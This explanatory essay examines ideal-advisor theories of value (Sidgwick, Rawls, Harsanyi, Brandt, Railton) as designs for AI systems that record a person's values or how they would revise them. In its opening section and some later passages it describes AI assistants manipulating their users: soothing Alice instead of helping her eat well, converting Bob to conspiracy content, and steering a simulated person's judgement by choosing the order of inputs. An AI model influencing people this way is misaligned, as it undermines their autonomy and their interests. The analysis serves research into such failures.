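# Ideal-advisor theories of value as templates for freezing how a person would revise their values

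## Freezing what a person values, and freezing how they would revise it

In moral philosophy, ideal-advisor theories hold that what is good for a person depends on what an informed and rational version of that person would want for them. They belong to a wider group, the full-information theories, which tie a person's good to what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. All of these theories start from the observation that people often want things because they have the facts wrong, and that getting those things does them no good.

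Philosophers developed ideal-advisor theories to explain what a person's good consists in. Some writers on artificial intelligence have since read them more as a method. The designers of an AI system that acts for someone could record that person as they are now, and the system could settle new questions by working out how the recorded person would change their mind if better informed. It is not obvious why anyone would consult the record when they could ask the living person.

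### Why freeze anything

The simplest rule for an AI assistant is to do what the person asks. A post on the forum LessWrong that crazy88 co-wrote describes the standard problem with this rule. Someone wants to drink from a glass because they think it contains water, but it contains bleach. An assistant that follows the rule would hand them the glass.

A designer might therefore design the system to do what the person will be glad of afterwards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how this goes wrong. In their opening story Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the assistant has been trained with rewards for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries satisfies her more than urging her to eat well, so it soothes her instead.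 Alice ends up eating badly but content, and she approves of what the assistant did, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the first instruction.

Carroll and colleagues model the problem formally by extending the Markov decision process, the usual model in reinforcement learning. A standard Markov decision process has states, actions, a rule for how actions change states, and one reward function that scores every step. They add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how the person evaluates things, and let the system's actions change θ. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can score well under one θ and badly under another.

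The paper's example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a believer who likes them. Suppose each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time. The first conspiracy item scores −100, because Bob still dislikes such things, and every later one scores +100. Over three or more steps, the best-scoring policy is to convert him and keep showing him conspiracy theories. The paper also proves a more general result for simple cases with two reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the average reward available after the change clearly exceeds the best average available without it, influence is always optimal over a long enough planning horizon. The system can influence Bob without aiming to manipulate him, because it learns to predict his reactions as part of its environment, and some of those reactions score higher than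 others.

How far deployed systems do this is less settled than the arithmetic. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of, but does not measure, "preference laundering", in which a personalised model gradually shifts its users in commercially or politically valuable directions while appearing to serve them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite stronger evidence. In a Facebook experiment on 689,003 people, changes to the feed shifted the emotions that users expressed, and in a randomised study before the 2018 US election, people who lost access to Facebook became less politically polarised. These results show that platforms do more than serve wishes their users already had, but not that they change anyone's deepest values.

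One response is for the designer to record Bob's initial evaluations, θ₀, and score every later step by them. Converting Bob then gains nothing directly, because the converted Bob's approval no longer counts. Carroll and colleagues accept that this removes the direct incentive to change him, but show that it has drawbacks.

If Bob was already a believer when his preferences were recorded, the system works to keep him one, and if he drifts away by chance, the best-scoring policy pulls him back. They call this lock-in. A therapy chatbot that learned Charlie's preferences while Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought would go on encouraging those patterns, even if Charlie was bound to question them later. Updating the record from time to time may not help, since a person whose preferences the system has kept from changing will restate the old ones.

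A fixed standard also doesn't guarantee that the system leaves the person alone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek badly wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he was in it. A system that scores by his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though each step scores −10 by the values he holds later.

### Verdicts and dispositions

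Lock-in comes from keeping only what the person thought, and not how they change their mind. A friend's disagreement can lead one person to drop a belief and another to hold it more firmly, and some people are moved more by meeting somebody affected than by statistics. A revision disposition is a person's tendency to change their values in a particular way when given particular information, experience or argument. It is as much a fact about the person on the day of the recording as their preferences are, so in principle a designer could record it too.

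This reference uses two working terms of its own to distinguish the options. A *frozen verdict* is a value judgement recorded at one moment and kept unchanged. A *frozen disposition* is a record of how a person at one moment would revise their judgements, which a system consults later when it receives new inputs. A designer takes either one from a *snapshot*, the record of the person at the chosen time.

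Let s₀ be the person's state at the snapshot, consisting of their beliefs, wants, feelings and habits of thought. Let U be an update rule that takes a state and an input and gives a new state, so that a chosen sequence of inputs i₁, …, iₙ produces U(s₀, i₁) = s₁, U(s₁, i₂) = s₂, and so on up to sₙ. Let R be a readout that gets a value judgement from a state, for instance by putting a question to it. Freezing a verdict means keeping R(s₀), and the rest can be discarded. Freezing a disposition means keeping s₀ and U, running them on the new inputs, and reporting R(sₙ).

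Carroll and colleagues' model contains something like U, since its transition rule specifies how θ changes. In their model, the living Bob undergoes these changes, whereas a frozen disposition applies them to the record without involving him.

"Frozen" describes the starting point, but not necessarily any later state. The tendencies that drive revision are part of the state, and an input can alter them. Suppose a conspiracy video leaves Bob distrustful of newspapers. He now rejects a newspaper correction that would have persuaded him at s₀. Had he read the correction first, the video might not have convinced him. The same two inputs can lead to different end states depending on their order, which is what path dependence means. A change in how someone revises can be welcome, as when a statistics course makes them a better judge of the next study they read. Either way, after a few steps the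 simulated person may be revising in ways that the person at s₀ never would have.

A designer can keep oddities from accumulating by going back to s₀ for every new question, but then learning doesn't accumulate either.

A frozen disposition keeps most of the protection that made freezing attractive. Changing the living person alters neither s₀ nor U, so a system gains nothing directly by doing so. But whoever selects the inputs can steer the readout, and if the AI selects them, it can look for the sequence that ends in a convenient judgement. Derek's problem also remains. Carroll and colleagues find that when a system judges everything by one privileged reward function, pursuing even a well-chosen standard can push the living person away from it. They count extrapolated volition, an AI proposal of this general kind, as an example of this approach.

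### Bleach, pi and a teacher's accent

In the bleach example, the person at s₀ is thirsty, wants water and believes that the glass holds water. If the designer froze the verdict "I want that glass", the system gives the person bleach. If the designer froze the disposition instead, the system feeds in "the glass contains bleach", U produces a person who believes it, and the readout is a request for water from somewhere else.

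That version assumes the person believes the warning, but real people do not believe everything they hear. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests another approach in a comment under crazy88's post. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer. In the comment, he notes that an accurate model of the person predicts that they will drink. But if the model separates what the person ultimately values from what they believe about the world, the system can replace the person's beliefs with its own knowledge and run the decision again, and the result is water. This changes s₀ directly, without persuasion, so it works even on someone who would have dismissed the warning. However, it depends on a clean separation of values from beliefs, and Yudkowsky adds that a predictively accurate model of human decisions would be highly messy.

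A simpler repair is to record the person's ends. Had the designer recorded "I want water" instead of "I want that glass", a frozen verdict would have been enough, provided the system had accurate information about what was in the glass. *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, by the economist John Harsanyi, describes a case with the same structure. A man called Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, which is useless against it, because he believes it is better than medicine A, which would work. Ron's aim is to get well, and that aim needs no revising. When the mistake concerns only the means, a record of the person's ends and good information are enough, and nobody has to model how the person changes their mind.

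Frozen dispositions are useful when information changes the end itself. A possible example comes from the philosopher Chris Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014). He imagines wanting a slice of cherry pie for its own sake, without knowing that he has recently developed an allergy to cherries. If he knew how the pie would affect him, he would probably no longer want it. But Heathwood also offers a reading on which nothing is wrong with the desire. Getting the pie would be good in itself, and it is a bad idea overall only because it would frustrate so many other desires, such as the desire not to feel sick. On that reading, the effects of the allergy outweigh the end but do not change it.

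*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999) gives a clearer case. A mathematician sets out to prove that π is an algebraic number, the root of some polynomial with whole-number coefficients. π is not algebraic, and the mathematician would drop the aim on learning this. With a frozen verdict, an AI would be left with an impossible project and no guidance on what should replace it. A frozen disposition might at least indicate what this mathematician would turn to next.

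Information about where a desire came from can work in the same way. Rawls mentions aversions that people pick up when young through accidental associations, and Harsanyi describes how resentment of a bad teacher can spread, years later, to a stranger with a similar accent. Suppose someone dislikes a colleague for a reason like this and then learns where the dislike came from. Their beliefs about the colleague haven't changed, so means-end reasoning gives them no grounds for correcting the dislike. Some people would let it go and others would keep it, and Rawls allows that a desire with an unfortunate history may still fit well into a rational life. How a given person would respond is a fact about their U that no list of their verdicts contains.

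### Where the idea comes from

The idea that a person's good is what they would want if informed goes back at least to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics*. Sidgwick first suggests that my good is what I would desire if I could foresee and fully imagine all the consequences of seeking it. But a man may feel no regret afterwards, because some conduct alters people's "tendencies to desire" so that they come to want the lesser good. Sidgwick thinks it is all the worse if they live to the end as a "contented pig". He therefore revises the definition so that a man's good on the whole is what he would *now* desire if he could, at the present moment, accurately foresee and fully imagine all the consequences of every course open to him. Sidgwick thus described Alice's problem and its snapshot solution well over a century before AI assistants, although he ultimately preferred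 a definition that included a dictate of reason.

Rawls applied the formula to whole plans of life: the best plan is the one a person would choose after careful reflection, in light of all the relevant facts. He also saw that such a choice can shape future desires, since a person choosing an occupation uses their present desires to decide what they will come to want. His treatment of time fits poorly with a snapshot. He holds that the importance a person gives to the different parts of their life should not depend on the contingencies of their present perspective, and that the self at each time should be able to affirm the plan, which Derek could not do while writing verse he has come to hate.

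Harsanyi's version is the closest to engineering. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi (1977) separates a person's manifest preferences, shown in their behaviour, from their true preferences, which they would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. He wanted a way to call a preference mistaken that respected preference autonomy, his principle that a person's preferences can be judged only by that person's own preferences. In the later paper, Harsanyi restates the view using only the person's present preferences, actual or informed, and points out that this avoids the difficulties raised by changing desires.

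All three describe an improved person by their traits (full foresight, complete information, careful reasoning), but none gives a procedure for turning an actual person into that one. This is idealization, which the post by crazy88 distinguishes from extrapolation. Extrapolation starts with the actual person and derives a changed version by running specified changes or experiences. An idealized agent may be logically omniscient by stipulation, while an extrapolated agent has only what the process gave them and need not be ideal in any respect. Arbital's reference page *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes extending our current decision-making process in directions such as "What if I knew more?" A frozen disposition is a tool for extrapolation, which in the notation above reaches sₙ by way of U, whereas idealization specifies a final state by its properties.

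The difference matters a good deal to someone who has to build the system. In the same comment, Yudkowsky compares the builder to a chess programmer whom a philosophy student advises to have the program make good moves, meaning wise and highly informed ones. The advice is true, but no one can program it. Extrapolation at least has the form of a procedure, though the result then depends on which procedure the designer chose.

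### Four questions for any proposal

A designer who wants a record to stand in for a person has to decide what to freeze, what to feed in, what to read out, and when the process stops.

One could freeze anything from a single verdict, to a list of ultimate ends, to a person's whole state and the rule for updating it. The date also matters, because a snapshot from a different year of the same person's life may lead to a different answer.

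The inputs to the revision could include facts, arguments, vivid experiences and time to think. Sidgwick required a forecast "emotional as well as intellectual". Heathwood states the standard theory in terms of knowing and vividly appreciating all the non-evaluative facts. Evaluative claims are excluded because if the inputs could include the claim that some way of life is best, whoever chose the inputs could determine the conclusion. Restricting the inputs to facts still leaves open who selects them and in what order.

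The choice of readout affects which values are recorded. Harsanyi considers a drug addict who decides, after careful reflection, to break the habit but seldom has the will to resist the next dose. A readout of the addict's behaviour would record a preference for the drug, while a readout of their considered judgement would record a preference for treatment. Harsanyi takes the judgement to be the real preference, at least where the person's wish to stop seems serious. The wording of the question can matter too. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate.

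A designer also has to decide whether the informed person is choosing for himself or for his actual, less informed self. Heathwood repeats an example from the philosopher James Griffin, who might love caviar after training his palate. A system that follows what the informed Griffin wants for himself would give the actual Griffin caviar, which he wouldn't enjoy. The designer may also filter the output. Harsanyi excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice from his account of social utility even when they are a person's true preferences, so the person's own preferences are no longer the only standard.

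Rawls's rule for when living people should stop deliberating is that they should continue up to the point where the likely gain from a better plan is just worth the time and effort. The rule works because reflection takes time and effort. A machine that runs U on a stored record can continue for the equivalent of centuries using few resources, so the rule hardly constrains it, and every further step may change the tendencies that govern the next. The designer can stop if the readout settles down. If it keeps changing, the result depends on the number of steps, which somebody has to choose.

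## 1979: Brandt's test of which desires survive vivid information

The American philosopher Richard Brandt supplied the procedure that Sidgwick, Rawls and Harsanyi had left out. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed that a person test a desire by repeatedly calling relevant information to mind "in an ideally vivid way, and at an appropriate time". He called this process cognitive psychotherapy, though James Sennett notes in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt did not mean any particular school of therapy. A desire is rational if it would survive the process or if the process would produce it, and irrational if it would not survive.

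Brandt wanted facts and logic alone to determine which desires survived. He therefore excluded the therapist's prestige, evaluative language, outside rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation, all of which change people's desires in real therapy. Any of them could introduce someone else's values into the result. He hoped philosophers could then replace "good" with "rationally desired" without losing anything important.

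The test applies to intrinsic desires, which Brandt defined as those that would persist if the person stopped thinking about their likely consequences. The thirsty person's wish for the glass of bleach is not intrinsic, and learning what is in the glass easily corrects it. It is harder to see how learning a fact could weaken a desire for something wanted for its own sake, and Brandt needed a psychological theory to explain this.

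### How people learn and unlearn desires

Brandt relied on the theory of conditioning, which Adrian Piper sets out in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. In classical conditioning, something neutral occurs together with something pleasant until the person responds to both in the same way. Piper's example is an infant who gets condensed milk along with nurture and comes to crave the milk itself. Conditioning can also work through thoughts. A child who keeps associating play with a parent's disapproval may grow into an adult who dislikes relaxation and humour, because the dislike has spread from the original games to similar things. Psychologists call this stimulus generalization.

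Conditioning can also be undone. If the pleasant thing stops accompanying the neutral one, the response gradually fades, which is called extinction (Brandt calls it inhibition). In counterconditioning, something unpleasant replaces the pleasant thing. The most important process for Brandt is discrimination, in which the person learns to notice differences between things they had treated as alike.

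Brandt's key assumption is that thoughts can serve as stimuli in conditioning. When an adult pictures an afternoon of play and reminds herself that nobody will punish her for it, she goes through a trial in which play isn't punished. This explains the conditions in Brandt's definition. One trial does little, so she has to repeat it. A faint thought is a weak stimulus, so the thought should be vivid. Conditioning links things that occur close together, so the thought must also come at the right time. A drinker needs to think about liver disease while he wants the drink, since the next morning may be too late.

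Brandt describes four kinds of mistaken desire that the treatment should remove. Piper gives an example of each:

- A desire may depend on a false belief. Someone wants to be a stockbroker to satisfy his parents' wish for his financial security, then discovers that they care more about his happiness. (For Brandt's purposes, he must by now want the career for its own sake.)
- A desire may come from advertising or culture instead of experience, as when someone dislikes a low-prestige job that they would find satisfying.
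- People generalize from untypical cases. Someone whom a dog once bit assumes that all dogs are apt to bite.
- Severe early deprivation can produce exaggerated desires, such as a drive for wealth that began in childhood poverty.

Piper doubts that reflection would remove all these desires. A rich man who thinks about his poor childhood may congratulate himself on how far he has come and want wealth even more. Brandt also needed stronger evidence. Sennett points out that many of the therapies in question combine facts with relaxation or hypnosis, so their success does not show that the facts would work alone. The philosopher Norman Daniels, whom Sennett quotes, suspected that Brandt had used only a fragment of an adequate theory of learning. Later research supports this suspicion by showing that conditioning depends on how well one event predicts another, not only on whether they occur together.

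### Brandt's test as a template

An AI designer who followed Brandt would freeze a person's conditioning. The state s₀ would contain the strength of each desire and the associations that support it. The update rule U would be the laws of learning and the person's rates of extinction and discrimination.

Brandt's test uses the information available at the time, by which he means the accepted science of the person's day, facts supported by publicly accessible evidence, and the principles of logic. The result is the set of intrinsic desires that remain at the end. Nobody asks the informed person for an opinion, a feature that Peter Railton changed in 1986.

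Brandt's test is more extrapolation than idealization, though the word "ideally" reintroduces an ideal. Brandt admits that people cannot hold every feature of every option in mind at once, or even hold them equally, and so fall short of full rationality. A machine could simulate a person without that limit. The LessWrong writer gwern similarly argues in *Against utilitarianism* that the worry that learning enough would take lifetimes applies to humans but need not apply to a sufficiently powerful agent. But a designer who removes the limit alters the recorded person as well as informing them, and the altered person's desires may respond differently.

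If the limit stays, the order of the facts can decide the result. The following case is an illustration with invented numbers. Ines wants two things for their own sake: to be rich, after a poor childhood, and to be an actor, after years of glamorous films. Each desire has a strength of 10, and counts as surviving if it ends at 5 or more. One fact bears on each desire, and thinking about that fact for one session changes the desire's strength as follows:

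new strength = old strength × (1 − r × v)

Here r is how readily the desire weakens (0.6 for wealth and 0.7 for acting), and v is the vividness of the fact, from 0 to 1. Ines can give her full attention to only one fact in an evening, so the fact she considers first has a vividness of 1 and the other has 0.5.

| Presentation | Wealth | Acting | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth fact first | 4 | 6.5 | Acting |
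| Acting fact first | 7 | 3 | Wealth |
| Both fully vivid | 4 | 3 | Neither |
| Both half vivid | 7 | 6.5 | Both |

Ines learns the same two facts in every row, but the result is path-dependent. A system can therefore steer it just by choosing the order or vividness of the facts, even if its designer requires it to use every relevant fact and state nothing false.

Repeating the sessions doesn't solve the problem, because under this formula any desire that weakens at all eventually falls below 5. If Ines repeats the half-vivid session once, both desires drop below that level (to 4.9 and about 4.2), so now neither survives. Even a fondness for Christmas carols that loses only 5% of its strength per session would drop below 5 at the fourteenth session.

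In a passage that Piper quotes, Brandt worries that if a desire is irrational whenever reminders could conceivably weaken it, then so are a liking for Christmas carols, affection for one's mother and even the desire for one's own happiness. He answers that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reminders would actually diminish it. Piper objects that "would" still refers to an imagined situation, so the distinction fails. This objection seems mistaken. A wine glass dropped on a stone floor could conceivably bounce, but it would break, and we know that without dropping it. Brandt can therefore draw the distinction, but applying it requires finding out how a given person's desires would actually respond to reminders.

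The desires may well level off. Suppose Ines's desire for wealth would never fall below 2, and her desire to act never below 6, however often she thought about the facts. After enough sessions, her desire to act survives and her desire for wealth doesn't, whichever fact she considers first and however vivid each one is, provided she ignores neither. So Brandt had a good reason to insist on repetition, because it removes the path dependence when desires level off like this.

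But this requires every presentation to lead to the same resting level. An early fact may change how someone takes later ones, as the conspiracy video did with Bob. Extinguished responses also tend to return after a delay or in new surroundings, so a readout on the same evening may differ from one a month later. Joe Carlsmith later used path dependence in a broader argument about idealized values.

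### Many ways to show the same fact

The resting level may also depend on how the information is presented. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), David Velleman objected that the same facts can be represented in many ways, which may affect a person's desires differently. For someone deciding whether to have a knee operation, a table of outcomes, a film of the surgery and a former patient's account of walking upstairs could all be accurate and vivid, so requiring "ideally vivid" information does not determine which one to use.

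A designer also cannot avoid the problem by presenting the facts neutrally. In a review of research on framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) note that every message must take some particular form, and that the same event can always be described in many ways.

In experiments on consumers, Trendel, Mazodier and Vohs (2018) found that warnings about misleading advertisements and product recalls changed implicit attitudes more when they used pictures, text that evoked images or instructions to imagine the scene than when they used plain descriptive text. This was true even when both kinds of warning changed explicit attitudes by similar amounts. Implicit attitudes are the automatic evaluations that indirect tests pick up, while explicit attitudes are the ones people report. A designer who only asked people what they thought would therefore miss the difference between the formats. Brandt's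 test depends on conditioned responses, which are closer to implicit attitudes, so the format of the information could affect its results.

These are attitudes to products, which may be easier to change than an ambition or a friendship. Vivid information also isn't reliably more persuasive, and many earlier studies found no such effect. That doesn't help the designer much, because it means nobody can predict a presentation's effect just from how vivid it is.

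Brandt excludes relaxation because it isn't cognitive, but he allows repetition, vividness and good timing. Sennett finds no principled reason for this distinction. Someone who learns that a bridge is closed doesn't need to picture the barrier twenty times to believe it. If desires change only with this extra help, something besides the information is changing them.

A defender of Brandt could reply that the aids help a person take in what the information means. An example in David Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) supports this reply. In a careful test of which ice cream each taster likes best, the tasters might cleanse their palates between flavours, be equally hungry for each one and try them in varying orders. These rules give each taster an accurate impression of every flavour, and the organisers can adopt them without knowing which flavour ought to win. On the same principle,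 a designer could choose the presentations that best convey what an option would be like to live with. The principle is harder to apply to careers than to ice cream, because nobody can sample a career so quickly.

### When the facts have the wrong effect

Vivid information can change a desire that seemed fine, even when the information is accurate. Allan Gibbard gives examples in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). Someone who vividly pictures the other diners' digestive systems at work may lose the wish to eat in company. An honest official who dwells on everything a bribe would buy may start to want the bribe. By Brandt's test, the wish to eat in company was irrational and the desire for the bribe may be rational.

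Brandt can't dismiss the facts about digestion as irrelevant because, as Piper explains, he treats information as relevant if it causally affects the person's desires, and these facts do. He could say the diner needs more sessions. Disgust is often a conditioned response, and medical students usually get used to dissection, so the diner might come to distinguish the meal from what happens to it later and enjoy company again. But for someone whose disgust never fades, the test still gives the wrong answer. Sobel's principle does better here, because the contents of other people's stomachs aren't part of what the dinner is like for the diner.

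That principle does not help with the bribe, since the money might be as enjoyable as the official imagines. Brandt would add other facts, such as the risk of prison and the harm to the public, but some officials would want the money anyway. This is compatible with a theory that concerns only a person's own good, since taking a bribe may benefit someone and still be wrong. But it is a problem for an AI system that acts on the readout, because the system would be helping an official who was honest on the day of the snapshot to become corrupt.

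The test fails in the opposite way when facts have no effect on a desire. Brandt accepted that some desires resist extinction because people learned them so firmly at an early age, and that these are rational by his definition. Sennett applies this to an alcoholic who has lost his family, job and friends and still can't control his drinking. If no information weakens his desire to drink, the desire passes Brandt's test. Piper adds that the medical facts about his liver are not even relevant to the desire on Brandt's definition of relevance.

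Sennett suggests sorting desires into three groups instead of two: those that the facts would weaken, those that they would create or strengthen, and those that they would leave unchanged. This is an improvement for a designer, because the system could act on desires in the second group and treat the drinker's desire, which belongs to the third, as one that the test doesn't settle. It would then need another way to decide what to do about the drinking.

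Don Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) identifies a problem behind both kinds of case. Information can change a desire in a merely causal way, as a blow to the head might, and such a change need not be an improvement. Sennett makes a similar comparison with beliefs. A drug can alter a person's beliefs by disrupting how they normally form them, and nobody thinks this makes the new beliefs more reasonable. Brandt needs an argument that his treatment doesn't disrupt desires in the same way.

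A defender of Brandt can answer that a blow to the head can change desires regardless of the facts, whereas Brandt's treatment removes only desires that the person can't keep while thinking clearly about the truth. Many people would want to know which of their desires those are. It is also hard to call a change "no improvement" without an independent standard for desires, and Brandt was trying to avoid imposing one. This seems a fair defence of the test as a way to learn about oneself. It gives much weaker grounds for letting a machine act on the results without asking, because the person has had no chance to examine and reject the change.

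### Which year's science?

Loeb also objected that restricting the information to "the science of the subject's day" would make a person's good implausibly relative. Suppose two smokers, one in 1900 and one today, have identical lungs and conditioning. The science of 1900 might leave the first smoker's desire intact, while today's science removes the second's. Smoking would then be good for the first in a way that it isn't for the second, although it does them the same harm.

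If Brandt drops the limit and allows every truth as input, the relativity disappears, but nobody knows all of those truths. That may be acceptable in a theory of what a person's good consists in, but a designer has to run the test on information that somebody has.

A frozen disposition does help a little here, because it can be combined with later information. A system could apply the medical findings of 2026 to a record of someone's conditioning from 1979. The answers would still depend on the state of science, but unlike a frozen verdict, they could improve as science did. However, later findings may concern things the recorded person never encountered, and their old associations would then be a poor guide to how they would respond.

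### The missing rule

A designer cannot use Brandt's test without adding a rule for how the system presents information. The rule would have to specify the medium, order, vividness and number of repetitions, and how long to wait before the readout. Varying the order, as in the ice cream test, is an obvious start, but the system must then combine results that disagree.

Ines keeps neither desire if a desire has to survive both orders, and she keeps both if surviving one order is enough. Averaging the final strengths gives 5.5 for wealth and 4.75 for acting, so she pursues money. All three rules treat the two facts evenly, and Brandt's psychology gives no reason to prefer one of them.

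The designer could ask Ines, at the time of the snapshot, how she would want to learn things that might change her mind. She might want to hear from working actors before she sees any statistics, or to sleep on whatever she learns. A presentation rule based on her answer would at least be her own, but it would rest on preferences that have not gone through the test, and testing them would also require a presentation rule.

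## 1986: Railton's informed advisor

Brandt's test gives a designer the desires of someone who knows all the relevant facts, but the system acts for someone who doesn't. Suppose a woman wants to see a film and doesn't know when it starts. She should look up the times, but her fully informed self already knows them and has no desire to look them up, as crazy88 points out in a post. If her good were whatever she would want for herself once informed, looking up the times wouldn't be good for her, which is absurd.

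The philosopher Robert Shope named this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy in 1978. It occurs when someone explains a fact about a person by what would happen under some condition, and overlooks that the condition would change that fact. Here the condition is being informed, and the fact is that the woman needs information. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, extends the point to rationality, arguing that an actual person may have a good reason to become more rational that a fully rational version of them would lack. A system that copied informed desires would therefore predictably undervalue whatever people need because they are limited, such as lessons and second opinions.

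### Example or advice

The philosopher Michael Smith, adapting a case from Gary Watson, imagines a squash player who is furious after a humiliating defeat and badly wants to hit her opponent with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player walked over, she would lose control and hit her opponent, so she should leave the court and calm down.

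On the exemplar model, the player should do what her ideal self would do in her place, which endangers her opponent because her ideal self doesn't have her temper. On the advisor model, she should do what her ideal self, knowing about her temper, would want her to do, which keeps the opponent safe.

The American philosopher Peter Railton had already treated the idealized person as an advisor rather than an example to follow. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, starts with an actual person, A, and gives him unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with full knowledge of his body, mind, circumstances and history. The result is A-plus. We then ask A-plus what he would want A to want, or to seek, if he found himself in A's actual condition and circumstances. Whatever A-plus names is good for A. Railton explains in a footnote that he doesn't ask what A-plus wants for himself because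 A-plus already has full information and has no use for more, but might well want more if he were in A's place. So in the first example, the woman's A-plus would want her to look up the film times.

### Lonnie and the glass of milk

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but can't tell from how he feels. Milk is hard to digest and would make both his stomach and his dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids, and what will happen if Lonnie goes without them. He might therefore want himself to want clear liquids rather than milk if he were in Lonnie's place.

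This advice rests on a set of facts that Railton calls the reduction basis, which includes Lonnie's present tastes, his ability to acquire new ones, the effects of different drinks on him and which of them he can get. Railton holds that these facts, rather than Lonnie-Plus's wish, make clear liquids good for Lonnie. He compares the wish to an ideally informed person's judgement that a certain rate of radioactive decay has a probability of one fifth. The person judges this because of the physics of the sample, which doesn't depend on the judgement. In the vocabulary of later debates, Lonnie-Plus's wish tracks Lonnie's good, and the facts ground that good.

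For a designer, this makes the simulated advisor a measuring instrument, and Railton expects it to disturb what it measures. Giving someone the knowledge and abilities of A-plus may alter his psychology in ways that distort the result, and A-plus may be unable to set his own desires aside when he thinks about A. Railton concludes that we need a "perturbation theory" to correct for the disturbance, but he doesn't supply one. He also suggests that we could get from A to A-plus by many small changes of belief, since we often know how a small change would affect someone's desires. This works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the final result, which Railton admits is a big "if". It could fail for someone like Ines, who kept a different ambition depending on which fact she considered first.

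People also learn what is good for them without any advisor. As Railton continues the story, Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Still longing for the familiar, he sees a 7-Up sign in a shop window, drinks two lukewarm bottles and takes more back to his hotel. The next morning he feels much better. After several such trips he wants clear liquids whenever he is ill abroad and no longer wants milk, though he may never have worked out why. Railton calls this process the wants/interests mechanism. It supports his argument that interests are real, because on this account Lonnie's interests help to explain how his wants changed.

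Railton doesn't claim the mechanism is reliable. People can live a whole life without noticing one of their most basic interests, and they can learn from their culture to want things that are bad for them. Still, he expects that people will usually judge their own interests better than outsiders do.

A snapshot interrupts this kind of learning because the recorded Lonnie never gets a stomach ache. Unless a system simulates his digestion as well as his mind, or adds the living Lonnie's later experiences to the record, his wants will stay as they were before he tried the 7-Up.

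### Why the template needs two models

In the notation of the first section, Brandt's procedure starts from the snapshot s₀ and reads off the desires in the final state sₙ. Railton's readout has the form R(sₙ; s₀, c), which is what the person in state sₙ would want if he were in state s₀ and circumstances c. The designer therefore needs two copies of the snapshot. One goes through the updates and becomes the advisor, while the other stays unchanged because it describes the person who needs the advice.

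Suppose Lonnie has an AI system book his next holiday. If the designer keeps only s₀, the original copy of Lonnie, the system books the hotel whose brochure he liked, next to a building site he doesn't know about. If the designer keeps only the copy updated with full information, the updated Lonnie knows about the building site. But he also speaks the local language fluently, so he chooses a remote guesthouse where nobody speaks English, and the actual Lonnie spends a week unable to talk to anyone there. If the designer keeps both copies, the advisor avoids the building site and takes into account that the actual Lonnie speaks only English.

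The two copies can also come from different dates. This complication doesn't arise in Railton's definition, because his A is always the present person. If Lonnie learns the language after the snapshot, advice for the recorded Lonnie is out of date. The obvious remedy is to build the advisor from the old snapshot but give it a description of Lonnie as he is now.

That remedy weakens the protection that freezing was meant to give. Suppose a system converts Bob to conspiracy theories. An advisor based on the old Bob would then be advising a believer, whose new tastes are part of his circumstances. The advisor might want him talked out of his beliefs. Or it might conclude that Bob is now happier with his conspiracy videos, and then the system has gained something by converting him. The designer could update the advisor's picture of what Bob can do but not of what he desires. But people's desires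 can change for good reasons, and the advice would ignore those changes too.

Tubert, writing about the related question of what a person has reason to do, proposes a rule for which of the advisee's desires the advisor should take as given. Some desires rest on others through reasoning. For example, a woman wants to take the number 5 bus because she wants to go to the beach and believes that the bus goes there. On this rule, the advisor should take her desire to go to the beach as given, but drop her desire to take the bus if the bus goes somewhere else. Desires that rest on no others, such as a sudden craving for pickles, count as part of the advisee's circumstances.

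By this rule, Lonnie's craving for milk probably counts as a circumstance. The advisor needn't give in to it, since Lonnie's wish to get well also counts, and counts for more. But the converted Bob's taste for conspiracy videos may by now rest on no other desire either, and so may a dislike of a colleague that someone picked up from a bad teacher. Tubert's rule keeps both, although Brandt devised his test to remove desires like that dislike. A designer would need a further rule about where a desire came from.

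### A good that leaves its owner cold

Railton held in *Facts and Values* (Railton 1986) that whatever is intrinsically valuable for someone must connect with what they would find compelling or attractive, at least if they were rational and aware. Denying this, he wrote, would leave us with "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

Philosophers often quote this condition but disagree about its meaning. Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, discusses a woman called Ann, whose job feels meaningless, whose family manipulates her and whose religion shames her. It would be wrong to insist that these things are good for her anyway. On a strict reading of the condition, they aren't good for her, because she doesn't value them. Fanciullo objects that infants and dogs can't value anything in the relevant sense, yet things can still be good for them. Fanciullo prefers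 a looser reading, on which the person only needs to have some positive feeling in connection with the thing. A designer would need a readout of what the person values on the strict reading, or of what they feel on the looser one.

Railton's words "if they were rational and aware" allow for something that attracts A-plus but leaves A unmoved. Connie Rosati later built an objection on this gap. Railton's own response to it is psychological. Suppose a man wants something and wonders whether it is good for him. If he became vividly convinced that, once fully informed, he would want himself not to want it, he would presumably feel this as a reason to hold back, even if he still wanted it and logic did not require him to stop.

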